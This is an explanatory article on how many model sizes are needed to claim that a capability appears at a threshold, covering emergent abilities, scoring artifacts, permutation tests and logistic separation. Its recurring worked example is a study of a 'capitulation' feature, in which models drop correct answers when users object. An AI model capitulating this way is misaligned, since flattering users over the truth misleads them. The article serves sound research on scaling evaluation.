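# How many model sizes are needed to claim that a capability threshold exists

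## What does it mean to say that a capability appears at a certain model size?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers usually make one in several sizes. Researchers comparing these sizes often find that the small models fail at some task while the large ones manage it, and they report the size at which the change occurs. For example, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked inside eight models for a pattern of activity that indicates whether a model will drop a correct answer when the user objects. They found no usable pattern below 7 billion parameters and a usable one at 7, 8 and 14 billion.

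Statements of this form are threshold claims: a capability, an internal feature or a behaviour is absent below some size and present above it. Many of them rest on between three and ten models. A good deal can hang on them. If an unsafe behaviour really is absent below some size, tests on small, cheap models will miss it. If it was growing all along, the small models could have given some warning. (Company safety policies use "capability threshold" for a different thing, a level of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance as the trigger for new safeguards; such levels are the core of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and nine of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain them.)

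### The vocabulary of scaling

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts; 7B stands for seven billion. A training run starts with random parameter values and adjusts them step by step using a body of text. A random seed fixes both the starting values and the order of the text, so two runs that differ only in the seed can finish with different scores.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation C ≈ 6ND for the computation in a training run, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A larger model trained on the same amount of text therefore also uses more computation,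 which makes it hard to credit an improvement to size alone.

A model family is a set of models that one developer built with the same recipe. Examples include GPT-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Training data, architecture and recipe all differ between families, so *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) draws conclusions about size only within families. Pooling families can cause confusion. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the largest model has 35.5B parameters, of which about 3B are active at a time, and it scored below a 4.7B model from another family on the same eighteen tasks. Ideally, a size series, the set of sizes that a study compares, should come from a single recipe.

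Graphs of these comparisons nearly always use a logarithmic axis for model size, so the step from 1B to 10B parameters looks as long as the step from 10B to 100B. Two neighbouring points can be models that differ more than tenfold in size, and a change that looks sudden may have occurred gradually across that range.

What does improve predictably with size is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), as van Duijn and colleagues recount. Each doubling of size therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The Chinchilla study of 2022 took account of data as well, and its fit to more than 400 models was

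L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Both curves are smooth everywhere, and no particular size is special in either.

However, a smooth fall in total loss can hide abrupt gains in particular skills. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a simplified theory in which a network learns separate skills, the most common first, and its loss is roughly the summed frequency of the skills it still lacks. Each skill may appear abruptly, but if there are many skills and their frequencies tail off slowly, the total loss still falls smoothly. The scaling laws are therefore compatible with thresholds in particular abilities, but they don't predict where those thresholds would be.

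### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of such thresholds, defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) compares several competing definitions and reports that this one is the most used.

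"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models," by Wei and colleagues, lists abilities and the model size at which each emerged. In its table, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3, and truthful answering on the TruthfulQA test emerged at 280 billion in DeepMind's Gopher. Eight-digit addition emerged at only 40 million parameters in a version of Google's LaMDA trained to write out its intermediate steps.

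Wei and colleagues meant the table to discuss examples, not to show that any specific scale is necessary for an ability. They write that the scale at which an ability emerges "is not an immutable property of the ability". For example, one early study found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with 68B parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11B model with a different architecture.

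Even for one model family, the size listed in such a table depends on what counts as having the ability. Berti and colleagues report that GPT-3 models scored 1% on three-digit addition at 6B, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. The ability appears at 13B, as the table lists, if a score of 8% is enough, but at 175B if the model has to be right most of the time.

Zhao calls the informal definition incomplete for this kind of reason. The performance curve depends on the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule, so one has to specify all three before asking whether an ability emerges. The sequence can also be a series of snapshots of a single model during training, in which case any threshold is in training time rather than size.

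### Four shapes that get called a threshold

Suppose that someone has settled all this and drawn the graph, with the logarithm of model size, x, along the bottom and the score, y, up the side. At least four different curves could earn the word "threshold". (Whether the scoring rule itself can manufacture one of them is a separate dispute.)

In a **jump**, the score stays at one level for models smaller than some size c and at a higher level from c onward. Most people picture this pattern, and it is the worst case for safety testing because results from models smaller than c give no warning of the increase.

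With a **kink**, the score is flat up to c and then starts to climb: y = a + b × max(0, x − c). The slope changes at c but the score doesn't jump, so a model just above c is barely better than one just below. Wei and colleagues describe scores that are near-random and afterwards well above random, which fits a kink as well as a jump.

**A steep S-curve** has the form y = U/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))), where U is the ceiling, c the midpoint and k the steepness. The curve is smooth everywhere, and c is only the point where the score reaches half the ceiling. Zhao's monograph includes a solvable theory in which networks learn each skill along a curve of this kind. The GPT-3 addition scores could also lie on one. With a ceiling of 80.5%, a midpoint near 29B and k = 6.45 (taking x as the base-10 logarithm of model size), the curve passes through all three scores, and most of the rise happens as size grows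 about fivefold. This fit is not evidence for an S-curve, because a curve with three adjustable constants can nearly always be made to fit three points. But it does show that scores of 1%, 8% and 80% do not by themselves require a jump.

A capability can be said to appear at the size where a steadily rising score crosses a cutoff. If the score follows y = a + bx and the researcher counts the capability as present once y passes a chosen value τ, the capability appears at x = (τ − a)/b, although the score keeps rising at the same rate there. Zhao works through this case as a standard way for smooth progress to look like a leap. The threshold depends on the cutoff as well as the models, so raising τ moves it to a larger size.

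The result from Aamir and Bin Adil is closest to this last shape. They measured AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, and set a cutoff of 0.70 (the score also had to beat a baseline with shuffled labels). In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model scored 0.617, the 7B model 0.778 and the 14B model 0.720. The 3B model would also have cleared a cutoff of 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.75, only the 7B model would have cleared it, and the 14B model would have counted as lacking a capability that a model half its size had. They fixed the cutoff before collecting any data, so they could not have chosen it to suit the result. Their introduction calls the finding "a threshold rather than a trend", but their later description of it as a threshold effect on a continuous measurement is better.

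The shape of the curve determines how much small models help predict where the crossing will fall. On a gradual line, every small model helps. On a steep S-curve, early signs exist but may be too faint to measure, and below a jump or a kink there are no early signs.

### Four claims of rising strength

The sentence "the capability appears at 7B" can also commit its author to more or less. It may contain any of these claims:

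1. Larger models do better.
2. The improvement is sharper than a smooth trend allows.
3. It happens at size X.
4. Size causes it, and it would recur in another family.

Each needs evidence that the one before it does not, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. van Duijn and colleagues explain that this may happen where a wrong answer is the more probable continuation of the text. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. On the harder benchmarks, gains became unpredictable beyond about 84B parameters, and scores declined on three of them.

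A capability's appearance is sharp only in comparison with a smooth curve, so anyone who claims sharpness has to specify that curve. GPT-3's addition scores deviate greatly from a straight line but not at all from the S-curve above. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of their twelve benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence against sharpness in general than it seems, because their data pool many model families. If every family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would still rise gradually. The leaderboard data do count against a single critical size that all models share.

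Saying where a capability appears requires a number, which is often less precise than the headline suggests. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) studies language models that steer web traffic away from failing servers. Its central result is a "capability threshold" near 3B active parameters, the parameters a model uses for any one token. Models above that size cut server errors by about 88% compared with a fixed policy, while smaller ones were unreliable and sometimes did worse than no policy at all. Yet one model with 2B active parameters reached the higher level of performance and one with 3B did not. The paper calls the boundary approximate and keeps "3 B active" as the closest single-number summary, which is fair as long as nobody later quotes it as a measured constant.

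Testing a series of model sizes within one family directly shows, at most, a bracket, which is the gap between the largest tested size without the capability and the smallest tested size with it. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests of Qwen models, the bracket runs from 3B to 7B at their chosen cutoff.

The causal claim is the strongest, and readers tend to assume it is the one being made. On this claim, if a developer kept the data and recipe fixed and changed only the number of parameters, the capability would appear or disappear, and the same would happen with another developer's recipe. There was evidence against the second part from the start. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA at 137B parameters and GPT-3 at 175B were close to random, while Google's PaLM was above random with only 62B parameters and less training computation. They suggest better data and differences in architecture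 as possible reasons, but nobody had tested these one by one because of the cost.

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measures roughly how many pairings a model can keep track of within a prompt, on a scale that stops at 24. Pythia models of 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B scored 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4, which is flat across a 29-fold range of sizes. Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B scored 3, 10, 24 and 16. The Qwen results alone would suggest a size threshold, while the Pythia results alone would suggest that size has no effect on this ability. Across all the models measured, the median was 3 for older training recipes and 16 for modern ones. The paper does not conclude that the recipe caused the difference, because the two families differ in many ways.

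A second model family helps only if it is a separate test. Aamir and Bin Adil tested Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B alongside Qwen, and the 8B model scored 0.710, above the cutoff. But the two smaller Llamas derive from the 8B model, so they are not independent training runs. The Llama scores also rise gradually over the range where Qwen's rise steeply.

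## What can three to six model sizes show?

The weakest claim a threshold statement can contain is that larger models do better. A few model sizes can support this claim, and simple counting, without a fitted curve, shows how strongly they do.

### The ordering test

Suppose a researcher tests K models of different sizes against a cutoff fixed in advance, and m of them pass. In the pattern that Wei and colleagues call emergence, the models that pass are exactly the m largest. If size did not affect the result, every set of m models would be equally likely to be the set that passes. There are C(K, m) = K!/(m!(K − m)!) such sets, and only one consists of the m largest, so the probability of getting the emergent pattern by chance is 1/C(K, m).

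| Models that pass | Possible sets | Probability that they are the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1/3 (0.33) |
| 2 of 4 | 6 | 1/6 (0.17) |
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 1/10 (0.10) |
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 1/20 (0.05) |
| 3 of 7 | 35 | 1/35 (0.03) |

These probabilities are p-values, and scientists conventionally want one of 0.05 or less. This kind of test compares a result with all its possible rearrangements. The observed arrangement always counts as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by their number, as *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains. The only way to lower this minimum is to test more models, since asking each model ten times as many questions doesn't change the number of possible arrangements.

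The table's figures also apply only if the researcher predicted the direction. They double if the researcher would also have reported an ability found only in small models. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, gives 0.10 as the smallest possible two-sided p-value for three values against three, and warns that its standard rank test can never produce a p-value below 0.05 with seven or fewer values in total.

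In Aamir and Bin Adil's study of capitulation, two of five Qwen sizes and one of three Llama sizes passed. If passes were distributed at random, the chance that they would all fall on the largest models is 1/10 for Qwen and 1/3 for Llama. The 1/10 slightly overstates the evidence, because the smallest Qwen model had only 17 questions on which it sometimes kept its answer and sometimes dropped it, so it may have failed for lack of data. Without that model, two of four Qwen sizes passed, and the chance rises to 1/6.

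Some threshold claims depend on a single failing model. If size had no effect, the probability that this model would be the smallest of K sizes is 1/K, so reaching 0.05 would take twenty sizes. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark of skills that models need in order to act as agents, claims that "emergence happens at a critical model size" on the basis of four Qwen3 models. On its software engineering tasks, they averaged 24.3, 38.8, 41.6 and 41.6, from smallest to largest. If the three largest count as passing, the probability is 1/4. With only one model below the supposed threshold, we also can't tell whether scores below it are flat or already rising. Two 3B models from other families scored about the same as the 1.7B Qwen model, which *APTBench* attributes mainly to training data.

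*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that mathematical reasoning emerges only at 546 million parameters or more. Its additional models had 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, so this threshold also has only one model below it.

These probabilities apply only if the researchers chose the cutoff before seeing the scores, as in the capitulation study. A researcher who sees the scores first has several chances to find a size cutoff where every model above it outscores every model below it. If the scores are in random order, such a cutoff exists half the time with three models and 36% of the time with six.

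### Using the whole ranking

Sorting models into passes and failures throws away information about the order of their scores. If model size had no effect, all K! orders of K scores would be equally likely, so four scores would rise at every step with probability 1/24.

Several short series can also give stronger evidence together than any one of them gives alone. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) studied how far a model's internal activity reveals features of the answer it is about to write. It covered two families with three sizes each and two families with two, and found that larger models did better within each family. If the order was perfect in all four, and the families are independent, the probability of that result by chance if size had no effect is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/144. That is good evidence that size helps, although each series is too short to show the shape of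 the trend. The pattern did not hold across families, so pooling the ten models into one ranking would have obscured it.

The ranking can also weaken a claim. Among the five Qwen models in the capitulation study, the score rises with size in six of the ten pairs and falls in four. About 41% of random orders would have at least six rising pairs. A threshold could still exist, because under a true jump the order of the models on each side is noise. But it means the evidence for an effect of size in that family comes almost entirely from the split at the cutoff.

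Neither way of counting measures sharpness. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code completion in contexts that tempt models to invent things, provides a clear example. Its Qwen models scored as follows:

| Model size | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 43.6% |
| 1.5B | 64.7% |
| 3B | 76.7% |
| 7B | 71.1% |
| 14B | 81.5% |
| 32B | 84.5% |

Only one neighbouring pair is out of order. Six of the 720 possible orders are at least this good, so the probability of getting one by chance is 1/120, which is strong evidence that larger models tend to do better on this test. *Delulu* makes the further claim that the first step is a "capability threshold", below which models lack the understanding that the task needs.

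However, the first step triples the model size, while the second only doubles it. The score rose by 13.3 points per doubling between 0.5B and 1.5B and by 12.0 points between 1.5B and 3B, so it rose only slightly faster across the supposed threshold than just after it.

### A gradual rise can hide in the gap

The *Delulu* scores at least include some intermediate values. Often the score goes from near zero to near the maximum between two neighbouring models, and a smooth curve may then fit the data as well as a jump does.

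Meta released its Llama 2 chat models at 7B, 13B and 70B, and *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* used all three. Imagine a task on which the 13B model scores 2% and the 70B model 98%. With a ceiling of 100%, the S-curve described earlier, known as the logistic curve, becomes p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))), where p is the score as a proportion and x is now the natural logarithm of model size. Rearranging gives

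ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(x − c).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It rises in a straight line with x, so two points are enough to fix the curve:

1. The log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 at 13B and ln(0.98/0.02) = +3.89 at 70B, a change of 7.78.
2. The distance between the models is ln(70/13) = 1.68.
3. The steepness is therefore k = 7.78/1.68 = 4.62.
4. Going from 10% to 90% means going from log-odds of −2.20 to +2.20, a change of 4.39. This takes 4.39/4.62 = 0.95 units of x, and e^0.95 is about 2.6.

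On this curve, a model would reach 10% at about 19B, 50% at 30B and 90% at 49B, so going from 10% to 90% takes a model about 2.6 times as large. A developer who trained models at those sizes would see the ability improve in stages.

The 7B model can't help distinguish the logistic curve from a jump, because the curve gives it a score of 0.1%, almost the same as the zero a jump would predict. A straight line between the two scores also fits perfectly, as does a jump at any size between 13B and 70B. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 4.1-fold increase in model size on the straight line and no increase with a jump.

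Even scores of exactly 0% and 100% would not establish that a threshold exists. On a 50-question test, a model with a true success rate of 2% has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting every question wrong.

A smaller gap between model sizes would fix this. If the same two scores came from models that differed in size by only a factor of two, the logistic curve would go from 10% to 90% within a factor of 1.5 in size. That would be a much stronger reason to call the change sharp.

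### Perfect separation

Researchers may instead fit a logistic curve to the passes and failures themselves, with p as the probability that a model of a given size passes. Software normally fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values of k and c that make the observed results most probable. This method breaks down if every small model fails and every large one passes, a pattern statisticians call perfect, or complete, separation.

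The five Qwen models in the capitulation study are an example, since those of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B failed and those of 7B and 14B passed. Put the midpoint at 4.6B, halfway between 3B and 7B on a logarithmic axis, and try steeper and steeper curves:

| Steepness k | Growth in size from 10% to 90% | Probability of the observed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81-fold | 0.19 |
| 5 | 2.4-fold | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 0.97 |
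| 20 | 1.2-fold | 0.9996 |

Each steeper curve fits better because it moves the predicted probability of success closer to 0 for the models that failed and closer to 1 for those that passed. The probability of the observed results approaches 1 without reaching it, so no finite value of k is best and the fitted curve approaches a vertical step. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that the estimate is infinite exactly when the data are separated, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) recounts.

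In the first row of the table, the chance of passing rises so slowly that going from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in size. Even so, these five models would produce a clean split about one time in five. An infinitely sharp threshold would make that split only about five times as likely.

A pass/fail curve can be steep even when the underlying score rises steadily. If a steadily rising score crosses the cutoff with no noise, the cutoff separates passing models from failing ones perfectly, and the fitted slope is infinite. Aamir and Bin Adil found weak but detectable signals in four of the five models that failed, across both families.

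Software doesn't always warn the user about this. It may stop after a set number of steps and print a large but finite slope. Programs use different stopping rules, so their estimates from the same separated data can vary considerably, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*.

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure how strong a stimulus must be before a person notices it. *The four possible data scenarios*, a guide from the makers of the measurement program Palamedes Toolbox, includes ten sets of simulated data. All ten come from the same smooth S-curve, with ten trials at each of five intensities, but a step fits some of the sets better than any S-curve does. The guide attributes this to intensities that were too far apart or to too few trials. Both problems are common in comparisons of model sizes.

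### What the standard remedies recover

Researchers can still test direction under separation, but the choice of test matters. The usual Wald test divides the estimated slope by its standard error, which grows faster than the slope under separation. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey, 2023) gives an extreme example, with 500 successes in one group and 500 failures in the other. A standard routine in the statistical language R returns a p-value of 0.998, as if the groups did not differ. Rainey recommends the likelihood ratio test, which compares the best fit with an effect to the best fit without one.

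That advice comes from simulations with at least 50 observations, and it doesn't apply to five. For the Qwen models, the best fit with no effect of size gives each model a 2/5 chance of passing, so the observed results have a probability of (2/5)² × (3/5)³ = 0.035. With an effect of size, that probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. The usual large-sample formula converts the ratio of these two probabilities into a p-value of about 0.01. With so few models, it is better to count the possible outcomes directly. Of the ten possible pairs of passing models, two separate perfectly by size (the two largest and the two smallest), so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.2.

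To get a finite slope, statisticians add information from outside the data. Firth's method, from 1993, multiplies the likelihood by a penalty called the Jeffreys prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior distribution that specifies which slopes are plausible. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) proposes a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5, a bell-shaped curve that favours modest slopes but allows an occasional very large one.

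Both methods produce usable curves. They give every size a sensible probability of passing, instead of the zeros and ones of a step, and they keep the uncertainty about sizes inside the gap. But neither can recover the steepness. Rainey's technical appendix of 2016 proves that under separation, for large slopes, the answer from a Bayesian fit is proportional to the prior. In the Qwen example, all slopes above 10 explain the results almost equally well. If the slope is above 10, the Cauchy prior gives it about a 50% chance of also being above 20. For the same five models, a normal prior with the same centre and scale gives it a chance of less than one in a billion.

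Choosing the prior automatically doesn't solve this problem. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that the Jeffreys prior often adds too much information and gives narrower confidence intervals than even highly sceptical priors do. The slope from a penalised fit to five models will usually change a lot under other reasonable priors, so a paper that reports a finite slope from such a fit should show how much it changes.

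The alternative is to collect more data. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* simulated studies in which researchers start with 80 to 500 observations and add more until the separation disappears. This worked adequately, though less efficiently than applying Firth's method to the original sample. For a threshold in model size, each extra observation is another trained model, and it may not remove the separation. If someone trained a 5B Qwen model and it passed, the gap would shrink to 3B–5B, but the best-fitting slope would still be infinite.

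## Can the score or the choice of axis produce the threshold?

Training more models adds points to a curve, but the curve's shape also depends on how researchers score the answers and what they plot on the horizontal axis. Either choice can make a steady improvement look like a threshold.

### Exact-match scoring

Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose five models of increasing size write 20-token answers, and each token is right with probability q, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability q²⁰.

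| Model | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 80% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 85% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 3 | 90% | 2.0 | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 1.0 | 36% |
| 5 (largest) | 98% | 0.4 | 67% |

Token accuracy rises steadily, while exact match, in the last column, rises from near zero to two answers in three. The slope of q²⁰ is 20q¹⁹, so an extra point of token accuracy raises exact match by about 0.3 points when token accuracy is 80% and by about 14 points when it is 98%. Errors in real answers are not independent, but Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that the formula still holds if q is the chance of getting each step right once all the earlier ones are right.

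Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), combined this compounding with a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power of model size N, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

A = exp(−L(c/N)^a),

where c and a are constants. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln A) = ln L + a ln c − a ln N.

Answer length appears only in the first term, so a longer answer moves the curve to larger sizes without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The steepness depends only on a, and going from 10% to 90% takes a 21.9^(1/a)-fold increase in size.

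GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this formula well. The curve through its scores of 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B has a = 0.93 and predicts 0.55% at 6B, which rounds to the reported 1%. On that curve, the score rises from 10% to 90% over a 27-fold increase in model size. The S-curve fitted earlier to the same three scores rises several times faster.

However, compounding can't explain all of that rise. With the Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.34, the same rise would take a model 8,700 times larger. The loss on the digits of a sum must have fallen much faster with size than the loss on ordinary text, and the formula doesn't explain why.

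### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models of 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers rose abruptly under exact match. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), the improvement looked smooth.

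Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to what the score means, but it doesn't show that performance was flat across the small models. A more serious weakness is that there were only four models, with a 26-fold size gap between the two largest. Four models are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump.

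The second test used BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules produced an apparent emergent ability. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, two rules accounted for over 92% of the cases. One was exact string match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability. Both rules are common, so they would appear often in any list of results. Rescoring Google's LaMDA models gave more direct evidence. Their abrupt gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

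Finally, the team produced thresholds on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly.

They also warn about multiple comparisons. With 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and 10 model families, researchers can search about 88,000 curves (they put it at about a million), and a few will look abrupt by chance. They conclude only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and explicitly do not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

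### Linearity and breakthroughness

The BIG-bench researchers had proposed two numbers for telling steady curves from abrupt ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use both. Let y₁ to y_K be the scores of K models in order of size, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to the smaller model. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps),

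breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps),

where a step is the difference between neighbouring scores. One very large step raises the mean a lot and the median hardly at all, so an abrupt curve gets low linearity and high breakthroughness.

These measures are unreliable with few models. Three models give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is their mean, so linearity and breakthroughness are always equal. Four models that improve by equal steps score 3 on both. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which has a breakthroughness of 8.5 and a linearity of 2.1. For the five models in the exact-match table, breakthroughness is 3.6 for tokens and 3.7 for whole answers, so it barely changes under the switch in scoring rule that makes the curve look emergent.

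Breakthroughness is also very sensitive to noise among the weak models. Suppose four models take a 100-question test:

| Questions right | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 50 | 24.5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 50 | 49 |
| 1, 1, 1, 50 | infinite |

The result depends on two or three questions. Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-bench with the same formula, which they call the emergence score. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's group counted a curve as emergent only if it scored above 100. On a 100-question test with four models, the score can exceed 100 only if it is infinite, which requires at least two of the three steps between models to be exactly zero.

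Neither formula includes the distances between model sizes. A straight line on a logarithmic axis, sampled at the four GPT-3 sizes, has a breakthroughness of 3.8 because the last gap is the widest. It would be 3 if the sizes were evenly spaced on that axis.

### Success rates too small to see

Improvement at very low success rates looks like a flat line. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models performed above chance, even under exact match. However, their graph has a logarithmic vertical axis running from one in a million to 100%, so a rise from 10% to nearly 100% fills only a sixth of the height. Berti and colleagues point out that such an axis makes this rise look small.

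Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, estimated small success rates with a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering a question until r answers have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at a limit such as 100,000 attempts.

In two series of models ranging from 30M to 2.4B parameters, small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rate rose steadily with size. An ordinary 100-question test would almost always miss these rare successes, since a model with that success rate has a 0.1% chance of getting even one question right. The test would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

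On most of Hu and colleagues' tasks, ln(−ln A) fell in a nearly straight line against ln N, as the compounding formula predicts. Using only the smaller models, they predicted the 2.4B model's score on a code-writing test to within 0.05%. On several other tasks, the line bent because improvement sped up as the models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. The improvement was still smooth, but extending the straight line would have underestimated the larger models' scores. They tested and rejected multi-step reasoning as an explanation, and suggest instead that the models contain several internal circuits for the same task.

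PassUntil works only where guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, chance gives 25%, which hides any small improvement. Short free answers can also be right by luck. For a task that asks which film a string of emojis represents, the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by accident. A few successes in 100,000 attempts are therefore weak evidence of an ability, and the steady rise in success rate with model size is much better evidence.

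### Opposite trends that cancel

An average can also stay flat while its parts change. If four models of increasing size score 50, 60, 50 and 75 on the easy half of a test and 30, 20, 30 and 55 on the hard half, their overall scores are 40, 40, 40 and 65. This looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though the scores on both halves changed with each increase in size.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) evaluated 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started rising again. They found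 similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-bench tasks.

Some hard questions mislead better models first, because a model has to understand the question fairly well to be misled. One asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. Smaller models gave the right option a probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four. The options they preferred included the one that would be right without the word "doesn't".

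Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty, which they defined by how well the models below the threshold did, so their easy group may include questions that weak models got right through a shared bias. As models lose that bias, their scores on those questions would fall even if they were not getting worse at the subject. Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the take-off from models below the threshold, and their forecasts beat a fitted S-curve. But they located the threshold by eye, from a graph that already included the larger models.

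### Failing the format

A small model may know the answer and still fail the test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow this idea from developmental psychology, where a child can fail an experiment because the instructions are confusing. They tested the same abilities in two ways:

- For reasoning problems, a model either wrote out its answer or had its probabilities for fixed answers compared. One problem says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more, and asks for the price of the coat.
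- For grammar, a model either read two sentences and replied "1" or "2" to say which was more grammatical, or the researchers checked which sentence it gave the higher probability.

The more demanding method gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A study that used only that method would place the threshold at too large a size, or report a threshold where the underlying knowledge grows gradually.

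Part of the gap on reasoning problems could come from guessing, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time, while a random written answer is almost never right. The grammar comparison is cleaner evidence because chance accuracy is 50% under both methods.

A score below chance can be a sign that a model is failing to give valid answers. When Zhao and colleagues partly reset a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, some versions scored close to 0% on a test where guessing gives 25%, because they weren't producing a valid option.

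### Parameters, computation and loss

The horizontal axis can show parameters, training computation or loss, and the same models may form a different curve on each. If all the models train on the same amount of text, computation is proportional to size, and switching from parameters to computation only shifts the curve sideways. But Hu and colleagues increased the amount of text in proportion to size, up to 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger used a hundred times more computation. The curve for such a series is half as steep when plotted against computation as when plotted against parameters.

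Models from different families can change order when the axis changes from parameters to computation. Zhao and Ren give about 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which works out to 7 × 10²³ operations, more than double GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B is therefore far to the left of GPT-3 on a graph of parameters but to the right of it on a graph of computation. Wang (2026) notes in *Coupled Scaling* that matching models on parameters answers a different question from matching them on computation.

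Equal steps in the logarithm of model size produce unequal steps in loss. By the Chinchilla formula, models of 1B, 10B and 100B parameters trained on 300 billion tokens have losses of about 2.30, 2.10 and 2.02, so the first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 0.19 and the second by about 0.09. If a score rises by 20 points with each increase, its plot against the logarithm of size is a straight line. Plotted against loss, the same score rises more than twice as steeply in the second half, which could pass for a kink. The reverse can also happen. Outlier features, which are unusually large values inside a network, appear abruptly when plotted against size but gradually when plotted against perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

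If a new axis keeps the models in the same order and smoothly stretches or squeezes the distances between them, it can create or remove a kink, but it can't turn a continuous rise into a true jump or a rising section into a flat one.

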